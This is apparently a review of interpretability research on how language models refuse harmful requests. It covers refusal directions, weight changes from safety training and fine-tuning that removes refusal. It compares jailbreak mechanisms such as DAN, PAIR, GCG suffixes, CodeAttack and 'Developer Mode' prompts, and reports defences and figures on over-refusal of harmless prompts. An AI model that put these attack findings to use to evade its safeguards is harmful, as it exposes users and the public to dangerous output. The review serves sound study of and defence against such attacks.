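Base models already refuse some harmful requests, contrary to what the idea of a coating suggests. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models. The models refused 48% of them on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions, and both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests. The exact rates are unreliable, because Kissane and colleagues detected refusals by their opening phrases and base models are sensitive to small changes in the prompt.

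In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the base and chat versions seem to refuse through the same mechanism. Adding the chat model's refusal direction to the base model made it refuse more, and removing the direction almost stopped its refusals. Safety training apparently strengthened a mechanism the base model already had.

But both models are newer than ChatGPT, so their pretraining text may contain its refusals. Developers may also have filtered that text or added synthetic conversations. Kissane and colleagues therefore tested LLaMA 1 7B, which was pretrained almost entirely on older text. It also refused about half the harmful requests, but in short, blunt statements, and removing the refusal direction didn't stop these refusals. In this family, safety training seems to have built a partly new mechanism. In a further test, reported in the discussion below the post, Pythia 12B, a base model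 with public training data, refused 13% of the time. The rate rose to 100% when the prompt described a helpful and polite assistant, although many of these refusals were claims of incompetence. One commenter noted that assistants in ordinary text quite often decline harmful instructions, which would be enough to teach a base model to predict some refusals.

*A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) identified neurons involved in refusal in Qwen3 chat models and found that the same neurons in the base versions already largely separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. In three of the four base models, the neuron responded to the harmful words themselves, whereas in the chat models it responded at the template tokens after the request. Training seems to have changed when the neuron is active more than what it detects.

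Reblitz-Richardson found much less continuity in Olmo. The direction that controls refusal after training had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its closest precursor in the base model, about twice the value expected by chance. The model's representation of moral judgements, by contrast, formed during pretraining. Post-training rotated it by about 40 degrees and then did not change it further.

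So safety training changes the underlying model, which can already refuse some requests before that training. Much of these models' knowledge of harm comes from pretraining. Safety training makes that knowledge lead to refusal, in some models by strengthening an existing link and in others by building most of it.

### A change in the weights that jailbreaks don't trigger

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied how safety training changes a model's weights. They ran most of their experiments on a tiny transformer trained on an artificial language. Each input combined a task with the material to perform it on, because neither alone makes a request harmful. Asking a model to design a bomb is harmful, for example, but asking it to design a bicycle or describe the history of bombs is not. They repeated some of the measurements on Llama-2 7B and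 Llama-3 8B.

Let $W$ be a weight matrix in an MLP step before safety training and $\Delta W$ the change that training makes to it. For an incoming activation $a$, the output afterwards is

$$(W + \Delta W)\,a = Wa + \Delta W a$$

The extra term $\Delta W a$ was close to zero for safe inputs and much larger for unsafe ones. It also pointed mostly in directions that the original matrix could not produce. In a simplified picture, $Wa$ always lies on a horizontal line and $\Delta W a$ adds height only for harmful requests, so later layers could trigger refusal based on the height alone.

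Jain and colleagues tested this by scaling the change that safety training made to the weights, using $W + \alpha\,\Delta W$. Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 recreates the effect of safety training, and going above 1 exaggerates it. At larger values, the model separated safe from unsafe inputs more clearly. For the weakest of their three training methods, going above 1 also made the model more resistant to jailbreaks without hurting its performance on safe inputs. This is good evidence that the change in weights causes refusal.

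They also built artificial versions of jailbreaks based on competing objectives and mismatched generalization. Two variants of the competing-objectives jailbreak succeeded 31.5% and 97.2% of the time against one of the trained models. The successful attacks barely triggered $\Delta W$, and the stronger the type of attack, the more the activations it produced resembled those from safe inputs.

This fits the idea of a gap in the coating, but it doesn't show that the model failed to recognize the harm. The researchers analysed only successful attacks, so refusal had already failed on every input they studied. They also concentrated on the last layers, which should reflect the coming response more than the model's judgement of the request. The result is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmfulness can remain detectable inside the model while refusal drops.

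### Why so many refusals share a direction

Jain and colleagues also report that safety training concentrated the variance in activations for unsafe inputs, with nearly 62% of it coming to lie along one direction, compared with 12% for safe inputs. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) proposes that such concentration occurs because refusals tend to begin with the same word.

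Labunets studied OLMo-2 1B, for which Ai2 released a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) after each stage of training. He looked for a refusal direction in every checkpoint, using 60 harmful requests:

| Checkpoint | Refusals of harmful requests | Effect of removing the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Few | Negligible |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Nearly all | Fewer refusals |
| Preference tuning | Nearly all | Far fewer refusals |
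| First round of reinforcement learning | Nearly all | Far fewer refusals |
| Final model | Nearly all | Far fewer refusals |

From supervised fine-tuning onwards, the direction at each checkpoint was closely aligned with the one in the final model, but removing it did more damage after the later stages. The checkpoints differ in data, objective and amount of training, so comparing them can't show which of these caused the greater damage.

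To see how the opening word could produce a shared direction, consider one training example in which the refusal should begin with token $r$. The loss is $-\log p(r)$, where $p$ holds the model's probabilities for all possible first tokens. The gradient of the loss with respect to the last layer's activation $h$ is

$$g = \nabla_h\big(-\log p(r)\big) = Wp - w_r$$

Here $W$ is the matrix that turns activations into token scores, and $w_r$ is its column for $r$. The product $Wp$ is an average of all the columns, weighted by the model's current predictions. Training pushes the activation against the gradient, towards $w_r$. If every refusal begins with "I", $w_r$ is the same for every example, whether the request was about poison or fraud, and only $Wp$ differs.

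Labunets measures this concentration with the stable rank, which estimates how many directions a set of vectors effectively uses. For a matrix $M$ with one vector per row, it is

$$\text{sr}(M) = \frac{\lVert M\rVert_F^2}{\lVert M\rVert_2^2}$$

Stable rank is the total squared length of the rows divided by the largest part of that total along any single direction. It is 1 when all the rows lie on one line.

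Now make a matrix $E$ with one row for each of $N$ refusals and one column for each token in the vocabulary. Put a 1 in the column of the token that opens the refusal and 0 everywhere else. Every row has length 1, so the numerator is $N$. Rows with the same opening are identical and rows with different openings are at right angles, so the largest part along one direction is the number of rows with the commonest opening, $c_{\max}$. This gives

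$$\text{sr}(E) = \frac{N}{c_{\max}} = \frac{1}{f_{\max}}$$

where $f_{\max}$ is the commonest opening's share. For 100 refusals with the same opening, the stable rank is 100/100 = 1. With four equally common openings it is 100/25 = 4. If one of the four accounts for 70 refusals and the others for 10 each, it is only about 1.4, so a few rare alternatives make little difference. Apparent variety can also be misleading. "I cannot", "I apologize" and "I am unable" all start with "I", so the stable rank for the chat models' answers in the study by Qi and colleagues can't be above about 1.04.

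The formula is exact for the training targets but not for the gradients inside the model, which also depend on $Wp$ and all the earlier layers. Labunets therefore paired 80 harmful requests with refusals drawn from pools of 1 to 16 different first tokens. The stable rank of the gradients generally rose with pool size, but its ratio to the stable rank of the targets varied between 0.5 and 1.9 at layer 7. So more variety tends to spread out the gradients, but the formula doesn't predict well by how much.

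He also took single, very small training steps and measured how the activations moved. Training on a refusal moved them along the refusal direction, and training on random English words moved them the opposite way. For refusals, the movements had a stable rank of about 1 to 3, close to that of the activations for harmful requests. This links the refusal direction to refusal training, although the movements matched the direction only partially and the calculation leaves out every token after the first.

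### What varied openings did to robustness

Labunets then fine-tuned copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. The copies differed in how many different first tokens their training refusals used: 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16, each equally common. He compared the copies at the point where each first refused at least 60% of the questions. In copies trained on more varied openings, the activations had a higher stable rank, and removing the refusal direction stopped fewer refusals.

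The result suggests that refusal depends on one direction partly because of repetitive wording in the training data, which developers could change. Labunets didn't test any jailbreak prompts, so the experiment doesn't show that varied openings protect against them. The attack it used requires access to the model's activations and removes only one direction, but an attacker could try removing several. The model is also small, and it was refusing harmless questions.

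Refusal also seems to depend on a small share of a model's components. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites one study that traces safety in Llama models to 50 attention heads and another in which 5% of neurons account for over 90% of the causal effect. A prompt has fewer parts to disrupt when the mechanism is small, and adversarial suffixes seem to disrupt refusal by capturing the heads that support it. But a small mechanism isn't necessarily easy to reach with a prompt. The evidence that eleven kinds of refusal have different directions also suggests that refusal involves more than one. It is still fair to say that refusal in many open models uses few dimensions, though the number depends on the training data and on how researchers count.

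### How refusal spreads to harmless requests

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse harmless ones, which a thin layer covering only harmful requests would not be expected to do. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three base models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals. The two larger models then refused more than 90% of harmful requests, but they also refused over 20% of harmless ones that sounded harmful, such as a question about killing a Python process (a running program).

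Refusal began spreading to ordinary prompts early. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probability of refusing to describe how a hurricane forms reached about 10% in the early and middle parts of training. That figure comes from a single prompt, and the model's actual answers remained good.

Lu, Xu and colleagues explain the effect with a rule for how training on one prompt $x$ changes the probability of the same response to another prompt $x'$:

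$$\Delta P(\text{refuse} \mid x') \propto K(x', x)$$

Here $K$ measures how similarly two prompts affect the model's parameters. $K$ was high between harmful prompts and those that only sounded harmful, and training hardly changed it. Teaching the model to refuse harmful prompts therefore also made it refuse prompts it already treated as similar. When the researchers trained the middle layers to separate the two kinds of prompt before teaching refusal, the model refused fewer harmless requests and stayed about as safe.

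This supports part of the thin-layer explanation, because ordinary refusal training seems to rely on what the model already treats as similar instead of teaching it new similarities. It also shows why developers can't thicken the layer just by training on more refusals.

### What later training does to refusal

A model may become less safe even when training preserves its refusal direction. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) studied Dolci, the open dataset that Ai2 used for Olmo 3. Models resisted jailbreaks less well after preference tuning on Dolci than they had after supervised fine-tuning. The researchers look for such side effects before training by identifying the concepts that distinguish preferred from rejected answers. Unsafe answers also rose slightly after Olmo 3's supervised stage. In OLMo-2 1B, the refusal direction stayed nearly the same through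 the later stages. These results come from different models, but together they suggest that training can weaken the direction's effect on a model's behavior without removing the direction.

Customers who adapt a model to their own tasks can also weaken refusal unintentionally. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning disturbed the structure behind refusal most in the middle and late layers. Some of this damage is easy to repair. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) examines a version of Llama-2 7B Chat fine-tuned on medical data. Writing the original model's refusal direction back into one layer cut the success rate of suffix attacks from 31% to 4%.

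### Undoing refusal on purpose

Deliberate fine-tuning removes refusal quickly. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps. The predictions for the first few tokens changed most. To test whether those tokens mattered, they repeated the full fine-tuning with a penalty for changing the predictions for the first five. The rate then reached only 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty. The penalty also limited the increase when the training data was harmless. Training on conversation summaries raised the rate to 23.4% without the penalty and 3.2% with it, and the model learned to summarize almost equally well in both cases. A company that sells fine-tuning could impose this penalty, but someone who has downloaded the weights can leave it out.

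If fine-tuning just strips off a layer, the model underneath should still recognize harmful requests. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They made each model unsafe in three ways: by training it to imitate harmful answers, by reinforcement learning that rewarded harmful answers, and by removing the refusal direction from its weights. All the altered models scored close to the maximum of 5 for harmfulness. The researchers then asked them whether the same requests broke safety rules, told them to reflect on safety before answering, and tried restoring the refusal direction:

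| How refusal was removed | Judges requests harmful | Harmfulness before and after reflection | Effect of restoring the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of harmful answers | Mostly not | Qwen 4.8 to 4.1, Llama 4.9 to 2.5 | Almost none |
| Reinforcement learning | Nearly as well as the original | Qwen 5.0 to 1.0, Llama 5.0 to 2.7 | Partial repair |
| Removal of the direction | Partly in Qwen, nearly fully in Llama | Moderate drop in Qwen, larger in Llama | Strong repair |

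The clearest evidence comes from models trained by reinforcement learning, which carried out harmful requests that they also classified as against the rules. In Qwen, a reminder to think about safety lowered the harmfulness score to the minimum.

Kabir and Tiganj conclude that imitation destroys the model's awareness of harm and makes it insensitive to reflection. Their Llama results don't fit this well, since reflection lowered the model's score slightly more after imitation than after reinforcement learning. Imitation also damaged Llama more generally, cutting its accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems from 76.9% to 2.4%, compared with 77.5% after reinforcement learning. A model this damaged might misjudge harmful requests because it can no longer follow the question. The methods also used different amounts of training, and the researchers ran each only once.

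Even reinforcement learning changed more than the model's refusals. When asked about things that don't exist, the altered Llama made up information 97% of the time, compared with 16% for the original and 12.5% for the version with its refusal direction removed. Rewarding harmful answers had apparently taught the model to go along with almost any request.

Refusal is thus easy to undo for anyone who can retrain an open model, and the evidence for a thin layer is strongest in this sense. This evidence is less relevant to jailbreaks, because a prompt can't change the weights.

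### Training refusal to go deeper

If shallow training causes jailbreaks, deeper training should prevent them. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B Chat on 256 examples in which a harmful answer could run for up to 100 tokens before breaking off into a refusal. They mixed in ordinary requests to keep the model useful. These are the attack success rates before and after:

| Attack | Before | After |
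|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized suffix, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimized suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Changed sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Changed sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The training examples closely resemble prefill attacks, so the large improvement against those attacks is unsurprising. Suffix attacks are a better test of whether deeper refusal training helps against attacks in the prompt, and about a fifth of them still worked. An attacker who knew about the training could also search for a suffix that suppresses both the first refusal and later ones.

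Other methods also extend refusal. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), training in stages suppressed unsafe words between positions 20 and 100 of an answer 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference tuning, and the models resisted prefills better. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety and reports large differences from the base model throughout the answer. Those differences alone don't show robustness, since a model can change at every position and still be jailbroken.

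*ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model assess the request and commit to a decision before it replies. The effect of training is then concentrated in the decision instead of the first words of the reply. When the researchers overwrote the decision, the reply became safer or less safe to match. The method removes an obvious target for attackers, but the reply still depends heavily on one short passage.

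In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) addressed depth and dimension together. They trained models to refuse even when the refusal direction was removed at randomly chosen layers and tokens, and when some answers began with 20 to 25 tokens of harmful text. Across four model families and six kinds of attack, including some that the training didn't simulate, attack success rates fell by about 95%. This is the best evidence here that deeper training helps against prompt-based attacks. As with the training on past-tense refusals, though, a successful repair doesn't prove what caused the original failures.

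Training a model to refuse partway through an answer should help least when the model never represents the harm, as may happen in languages with very little training data. The model can use a later chance to refuse only if something in the answer reveals what the request was for. Researchers could test this by giving a model trained this way the same harmful requests in English, in a cipher it can read and in Yoruba, and comparing how far into each answer it gets before it stops.

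## Whether successful jailbreaks share one mechanism

Xie and colleagues' training method reduced the success of six kinds of attack. This would be easy to explain if all six got past refusal in the same way. To test whether jailbreaks share a mechanism, researchers have to run several kinds on the same model and compare how each changes the model's activations.

### A vector that stops other attacks

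Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) argue in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* that diverse jailbreaks "may exploit a common internal mechanism". In experiments first released in 2024, they applied 25 types of jailbreak, including personas, forced openings, requests split into pieces and GCG suffixes, to 352 harmful requests. They tested four open chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: two sizes of Vicuna, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B.

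For each jailbreak type that worked well, the researchers computed a jailbreak vector, which is the difference between the model's mean activations on requests with the jailbreak and on the same requests without it. They took the activations from a middle layer at the end of the user's turn.

They then subtracted this vector at every token while the model processed jailbreaks of the same type and of other types. All of these jailbreaks had already succeeded, so the starting success rate was 100%. Subtracting a jailbreak vector reduced the average success rate to below 14% in every case, and to below 1% in Qwen, while subtracting a random vector of the same length left it at 57% to 71%. The vector computed from GCG suffixes stopped every jailbreak they tested in three of the models, although the suffixes are gibberish and most of the other attacks are readable text. Adding the jailbreak vectors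 to plain harmful requests produced success rates of 27% to 93%, compared with 0% to 19% for a random vector.

Ball and colleagues tested one possible common mechanism, that jailbreaks make a request seem less harmful to the model. They computed a harmfulness direction from harmful questions and harmless rewrites of them. In most of the models, successful jailbreaks lowered the activations' similarity to this direction, though less so in MPT 7B. But the size of the drop didn't correspond to how well an attack worked. An "evil confidant" persona succeeded on 97% of requests in Qwen with a fairly small drop, while attacks that bury the request among harmless writing tasks caused the largest drops but weren't the most successful.

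Ball and colleagues measured this harmfulness direction at the end of the user's turn, where activations may reflect refusal as much as harm. To address this, they repeated the analysis with a direction averaged over all the tokens in the request. The drop remained but was generally smaller, so part of the original drop may have reflected a weaker refusal signal rather than a lower estimate of harm. They describe this part of their evidence as correlational.

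### Probes that fail on unfamiliar attacks

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful prompts and ran the 10,800 attempts on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. (The total presumably includes the 300 plain prompts, since 35 times 300 is 10,500.) They then trained probes on the activation at the last token of the prompt to predict whether an attempt would succeed.

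When the training data included every method, the probes were right more than 80% of the time in three models and at least 70% of the time in the other two. Guessing would score 50%. Kirch and colleagues then left one of the ten most successful methods out of the training data, tested the probes on it, and repeated this for each of the ten. Average accuracy fell to between 41% and 64% in four of the models, depending on the model and the type of probe. It stayed between 74% and 79% in Ministral 8B, which they describe as having no explicit safety training. They concluded that different methods exploit different features of the prompt.

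These figures probably overstate the differences between methods. The training data contained equal numbers of successes and failures, but the test sets seem to have included all 300 attempts with the method left out of training, and most attempts in this study failed. A probe could rank successes above failures and still score badly because its threshold was wrong for the new method. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, would show how much of the drop came from the threshold.

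### How both results can be true

Ball and colleagues compared each jailbreak with the plain version of the same request, and tested whether changing the activations would stop an attack. Kirch and colleagues instead compared successful jailbreaks with failed ones, and tested whether a classifier could tell them apart.

An invented example shows how attacks can share a component that a probe fails to pick out. Suppose an activation has three numbers, and refused requests give (0, 0, 0). Successful attempts give (3, 4, 0) with method A and (3, 0, 4) with method B. The first number might represent the loss of refusal, while the other two depend on the method. Subtracting A's vector from the activation of a successful B attempt leaves (0, −4, 4). The shared first number is back to zero, so the model refuses.

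A difference-in-means probe trained on A gives A's successes a score of 3 × 3 + 4 × 4 = 25 and its failures a score of 0, so the threshold is 12.5. B's successes score only 3 × 3 = 9, so the probe classifies all of them as failures. The cosine similarity between the two vectors in this example is 0.36, while Ball and colleagues mostly found values between 0.4 and 0.6.

Each study also contains some evidence for the other's conclusion. When Ball and colleagues plotted the changes in activations, each type of jailbreak formed its own cluster, even the GCG suffixes, which differ from prompt to prompt. Kirch and colleagues used probes trained on all the methods to alter activations while the models processed 100 plain harmful requests. With the best probe, pushing activations in one direction raised average compliance from 21% to 41%, and pushing them in the other lowered it to 5%. Features learned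 largely from jailbreaks thus affected requests without one. Kirch and colleagues also say that universal features may exist in a form their probes can't detect.

The way Ball and colleagues computed their vectors almost guaranteed some shared component. The models usually refuse the plain requests and answer the jailbreaks, so the difference between the two should include a loss of refusal, whatever caused it. The transfer between attacks is good evidence that many jailbreaks put the model in a similar state just before it answers. It is much weaker evidence that they do so in the same way.

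### Harmfulness and refusal as two axes

Chua and colleagues tested whether jailbreaks work in different ways by separately measuring the harmfulness signal at the end of the request and the refusal signal just before the answer. On a plot with harmfulness on the horizontal axis and refusal on the vertical axis, plain harmful requests lie at the top right and harmless ones at the bottom left. If every jailbreak worked by hiding the harm, they would all move towards the harmless requests.

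They tested three attacks. DAN is the well-known persona prompt, PAIR has another model rewrite the request until it works, and CodeAttack presents the request as a programming task. The table describes successful attacks on Llama-3.1-8B at layer 27, where the two directions are nearly at right angles:

| Input | Harmfulness before the answer | Refusal before the answer | Both signals during the answer |
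|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | High | High | High |
| Harmless request | Low | Low | Low |
| DAN | High | Low | High |
| PAIR | Lower than for harmless requests | High | High |
| CodeAttack | Close to harmless requests | Low | Moderate |

DAN shows the same pattern as the professional role-play prompts that Chowdhury and colleagues studied. CodeAttack resembles CodeChameleon, the other code-based attack. In both cases, a direction found from plainly worded prompts may miss harm in code.

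PAIR attacks succeeded even though the refusal signal was high before the answer began, so not every jailbreak requires a weak refusal signal at that point. Chua and colleagues suggest that PAIR lowers the harmfulness signal because its rewritten prompts resemble educational questions. That could explain why the model doesn't detect the harm, but not why it answers when the refusal signal is high.

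The attacks' positions on the plane are also less distinct in Qwen2.5-7B, where DAN and PAIR both have moderate to high values on both axes, and DAN is closer to the plain harmful requests. Only CodeAttack is in about the same place as in Llama. The contrast between a persona that suppresses refusal and a rewrite that suppresses harmfulness therefore comes mainly from Llama.

The return of both signals during the answer is also uncertain evidence. Chua and colleagues found the later harmfulness direction by comparing harmful answers with harmless ones, so it may respond to dangerous words the model has just written. For each kind of input, they also plotted the token position where the signal was strongest, which makes any recovery look larger. The signal could still be useful to a defence even if it only reflects the text written so far.

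### Training the two signals together

If attacks succeed because harmfulness and refusal can come apart, training them to rise together should make the model safer. Chua and colleagues tested this with a fine-tuning method called HARC. For a harmful training prompt, let $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the cosine similarities between the activations and the two directions, each measured at its usual position. The loss is

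$$L = \max(0,\ m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\ m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

where $m$ is a target value. With a target of 0.5, a prompt that scores 0.6 for harmfulness and 0.1 for refusal has a loss of 0 + 0.4, so training raises the refusal signal. For harmless prompts, the loss instead penalizes any positive value of either signal. A similar pair of losses applies to the first 32 tokens of the answer.

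This formula adds two separate penalties without linking the two signals, so training can reduce each penalty independently. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that any coupling arises indirectly over many training steps. After training, the two directions were nonetheless much more closely aligned in the targeted layers.

HARC also trains the model to write refusals and penalizes changes to its answers on harmless prompts. The fairest comparison is therefore with a model trained only to reproduce the example responses, using the same data. These are the attack success rates, along with the share of harmless prompts refused on XSTest, a benchmark of safe questions that sound dangerous:

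| Test | Llama, original | Llama, ordinary fine-tuning | Llama, HARC | Qwen, original | Qwen, ordinary fine-tuning | Qwen, HARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 47.0% | 4.7% | 6.0% | 74.8% | 15.7% | 14.0% |
| Persuasion | 65.5% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 72.8% | 27.5% | 4.0% |
| Nested fiction | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 63.7% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| CodeAttack | 35.0% | 45.5% | 29.0% | 41.7% | 50.5% | 34.0% |
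| Average of the attacks | 43.0% | 15.7% | 9.2% | 63.2% | 25.7% | 13.3% |
| Harmless prompts refused | 10.9% | 23.9% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 33.9% | 2.6% |

HARC cut the average success rate by nearly four fifths in both models, but ordinary fine-tuning achieved most of that reduction. The two methods did about equally well against PAIR. HARC had a clearer advantage on harmless prompts, where models trained with it refused far fewer, but some of that advantage may come from the penalty on changing harmless answers rather than from coupling.

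After HARC training, the activations for DAN and PAIR prompts moved close to those for plain harmful requests, while those for CodeAttack prompts stayed near those for harmless requests. HARC also reduced CodeAttack's success rate the least. In Llama-3.1-70B, it brought the other three attacks below 1% but reduced CodeAttack only from 68.8% to 24.2%. This is consistent with HARC strengthening a signal that is already present, since CodeAttack prompts would produce little of that signal.

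These results are partial causal evidence. Training changed both the geometry and the success rates, but it also changed other things. The main comparison of success rates also leaves out DAN, the attack that best illustrates a gap between harmfulness and refusal. A cleaner test would compare a model trained with all of HARC to one given the same training minus the coupling losses.

### Refusal and agreement under seven attacks

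*JailbreakScope* covers six attacks besides CodeChameleon, and He and colleagues conclude that all seven weaken the head that promotes words of refusal and strengthen the one that promotes words of agreement. Their own figures for Llama-2-7B are more varied. In this table, 1 is the refusal head's average activity on plain harmful requests, or the agreement head's on safe ones:

| Input | Refusal head | Agreement head |
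|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| Safe request | −0.08 | 1.00 |
| GCG suffix | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| PAIR | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| AutoDAN | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| GPTFuzz | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| ReNeLLM | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 0.10 | 1.00 |

GCG and PAIR left the refusal head at full strength and activated the agreement head. GPTFuzz, which searches for effective prompt templates, weakened the refusal head and had little effect on the agreement head. DeepInception changed both. AutoDAN, another automated search, changed neither much. Only these two heads were measured, so other parts of the model may account for AutoDAN's success.

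The mechanism evidently depends on the model as well as the type of attack, since the same attack can have different effects even in closely related models. DeepInception reduced the refusal head's activity to 0.10 in Llama-2-7B but only to 0.70 in the 13-billion-parameter version. Arditi and colleagues had found that a GCG suffix greatly weakened the heads that supported refusal in a small Qwen model, whereas the refusal head in Llama-2-7B was unaffected.

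He and colleagues also report a strong correlation between the safety score their probes give an attack prompt and how far the prompt shifts the two heads. The correlation is weaker support for a common mechanism than it seems. They chose the heads by their effect on words such as "Sure" and "Sorry", and chose those words from the direction the probes had learned, so some agreement between the two measurements was built in.

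### A few changes for each prompt

Comparing averages for whole types of attack may hide differences between individual prompts. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) looked for the smallest set of changes that would make a model refuse a particular jailbreak. Its method, LOCA, starts with a plain request the model refuses and a jailbreak version it answers. LOCA uses sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many features that researchers can try to label, much like those in the work by Lindsey and colleagues.

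LOCA estimates, for every token and feature, how much copying that feature's value from the refused request would move the model's next-word probabilities towards those of a refusal. It makes the most promising change, recalculates the estimates and repeats. If $v$ is a feature's direction with length 1, a single change is

$$h' = h_{\text{jailbreak}} - v v^{\top} h_{\text{jailbreak}} + v v^{\top} h_{\text{plain}}$$

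so everything at right angles to $v$ stays as it was. In Llama-3.1-8B, six to eight such changes in the early layers were enough on average to restore refusal. Gemma 3 27B needed about nine in its later layers, Qwen3-8B about ten and Gemma 2 2B about twelve. Two earlier methods that Kumar and Ahuja adapted to the task often failed even after 20 changes.

In one case, a prompt told Llama to operate in a "Developer Mode" and asked about acquiring illegal firearms. Two changes in layer 11 restored refusal. One strengthened a feature for harmful requests at a template token before the answer, and the other weakened a feature for requests to write code. Kumar and Ahuja suggest that the attack had made the situation resemble harmless programming. Restoring refusal in an earlier layer took five changes, and the labels of the features involved made much less sense. They included text about newsletters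 and chemical companies, and the last change strengthened a feature for harmless questions.

LOCA shows that these changes are enough to restore refusal, but the attack may not have worked through them. The method can choose from a very large number of features and tokens, so it may restore refusal by changing features the attack never affected. LOCA also has to pair up tokens from the two prompts, which differ in length, and pairing them at random worked about as well as pairing them by position or similarity. Kumar and Ahuja suspect that most tokens in the refused request carry a similar safety signal. If so, LOCA may partly be adding a general signal to refuse rather than reversing something specific to the jailbreak.

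The locations of LOCA's changes do fit the idea that different jailbreaks affect the model in different ways at first but lead to a similar result. In Llama's early layers, LOCA mostly changed tokens in the request. By the middle layers, its changes had shifted towards punctuation and the template tokens before the answer, which are the same for every prompt. Kumar and Ahuja did not report how often different attacks required the same changes, which would test the idea more directly.

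### More than one way to refuse

These comparisons become harder if refusal has several components. Kumar and Ahuja cite work by Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), who used optimization to find a subspace of directions that controlled refusal better. A plane, for example, is a subspace containing every combination of two directions. Chua and colleagues cite research in which parts of this subspace corresponded to role-play and hypothetical framing.

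If refusal depends on three directions and researchers measure only one, an attack could suppress the other two and leave the measured one high, which could help explain PAIR. Researchers could also make the opposite mistake of assuming that a drop along the measured direction means the others have fallen too. To check, they could measure the whole subspace during each attack, then restore one direction at a time to see which brings refusal back.

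Whether successful jailbreaks share one mechanism depends partly on how "mechanism" is defined. Two attacks that suppress different directions in the same subspace share a mechanism if the term refers to the whole subspace, but not if it refers to a single direction. The difference between directions matters to someone building a defence when protecting one leaves another exposed.

### Late compliance and untested products

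Another possible explanation for PAIR is that the model starts to refuse and then complies anyway. He et al. found that for some PAIR prompts, refusal words remained likely up to the last layer before the first token. Measurements taken before or at the first token of the answer can't show what happens later.

Some successful jailbreaks produce an answer that starts with the same word as a refusal. Kumar and Ahuja describe one that asked for two responses, and the model wrote a refusal followed by a harmful answer in "Developer Mode". Another asked for a series of writing tasks numbered with Roman numerals, so the answer began with "I", as the model's refusals did. A plain request and its jailbreak version produced the same first word in 10.0% of pairs for Llama and 5.5% for Gemma 2. LOCA can't work properly on these pairs because it already treats the jailbreak's first word as a refusal.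 Kumar and Ahuja also judged the full answers to 50 Llama jailbreaks, and LOCA still did better than the two earlier methods.

The problem is probably worse in models that reason before answering, because the reasoning partly determines whether they refuse. An attack that looks successful at the end of the prompt could fail during the reasoning, or the reverse.

Most of the models in these comparisons have 14 billion parameters or fewer, with exceptions such as Llama-3.1-70B, and some date from 2023. None is a commercial product like the ones attackers used to develop their explanations, so even a complete account of DAN in Llama-3.1-8B wouldn't show why DAN once worked on ChatGPT.

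### An argument that some weakness is structural

The evidence so far concerns particular attacks and models. Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, argue from the structure of these models that some vulnerability is very hard to remove. They treat a jailbreak as a series of tiny changes to the numbers that represent the prompt. At each step, they look for changes that affect whether the model refuses without changing its judgement of how harmful the request is.

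Let $Y$ be the direction in a later layer that separates answering from refusing, and let $J$ be the matrix of slopes that gives the effect of small changes in the input on that layer. Then $J^{\top}Y$ is the input change that affects refusal most strongly. Let $P$ be the operation that removes any part of a change that would alter the model's judgement of harm. What remains is

$$R = P\,(J^{\top}Y)$$

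which Chen and colleagues call a refusal-escape direction.

Suppose a model's tendency to refuse is $2h + c$, where $h$ is the model's estimate of how harmful the request is and $c$ measures something irrelevant, such as tone. The gradient with respect to $(h, c)$ is $(2, 1)$. Removing the harm component leaves $(0, 1)$, so an attacker can reduce refusal by changing only the tone. This would be impossible only if refusal depended on $h$ alone.

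Chen and colleagues trace where these directions come from in a typical transformer. Some contributions come from attention and the MLP steps, which training can adjust flexibly. Others come from the steps that rescale activations, the wiring of the residual stream and the final mismatch between the harm signal and the refusal direction. Under their assumptions, these contributions behave like polynomials, which can't be zero throughout a region without being zero everywhere. So unless an exact condition holds, they are present almost everywhere. To eliminate the escape directions, attention and the MLP steps would have to cancel these contributions exactly while still producing good answers to harmless requests. Chen and colleagues call this a conditional trade-off between safety and usefulness.

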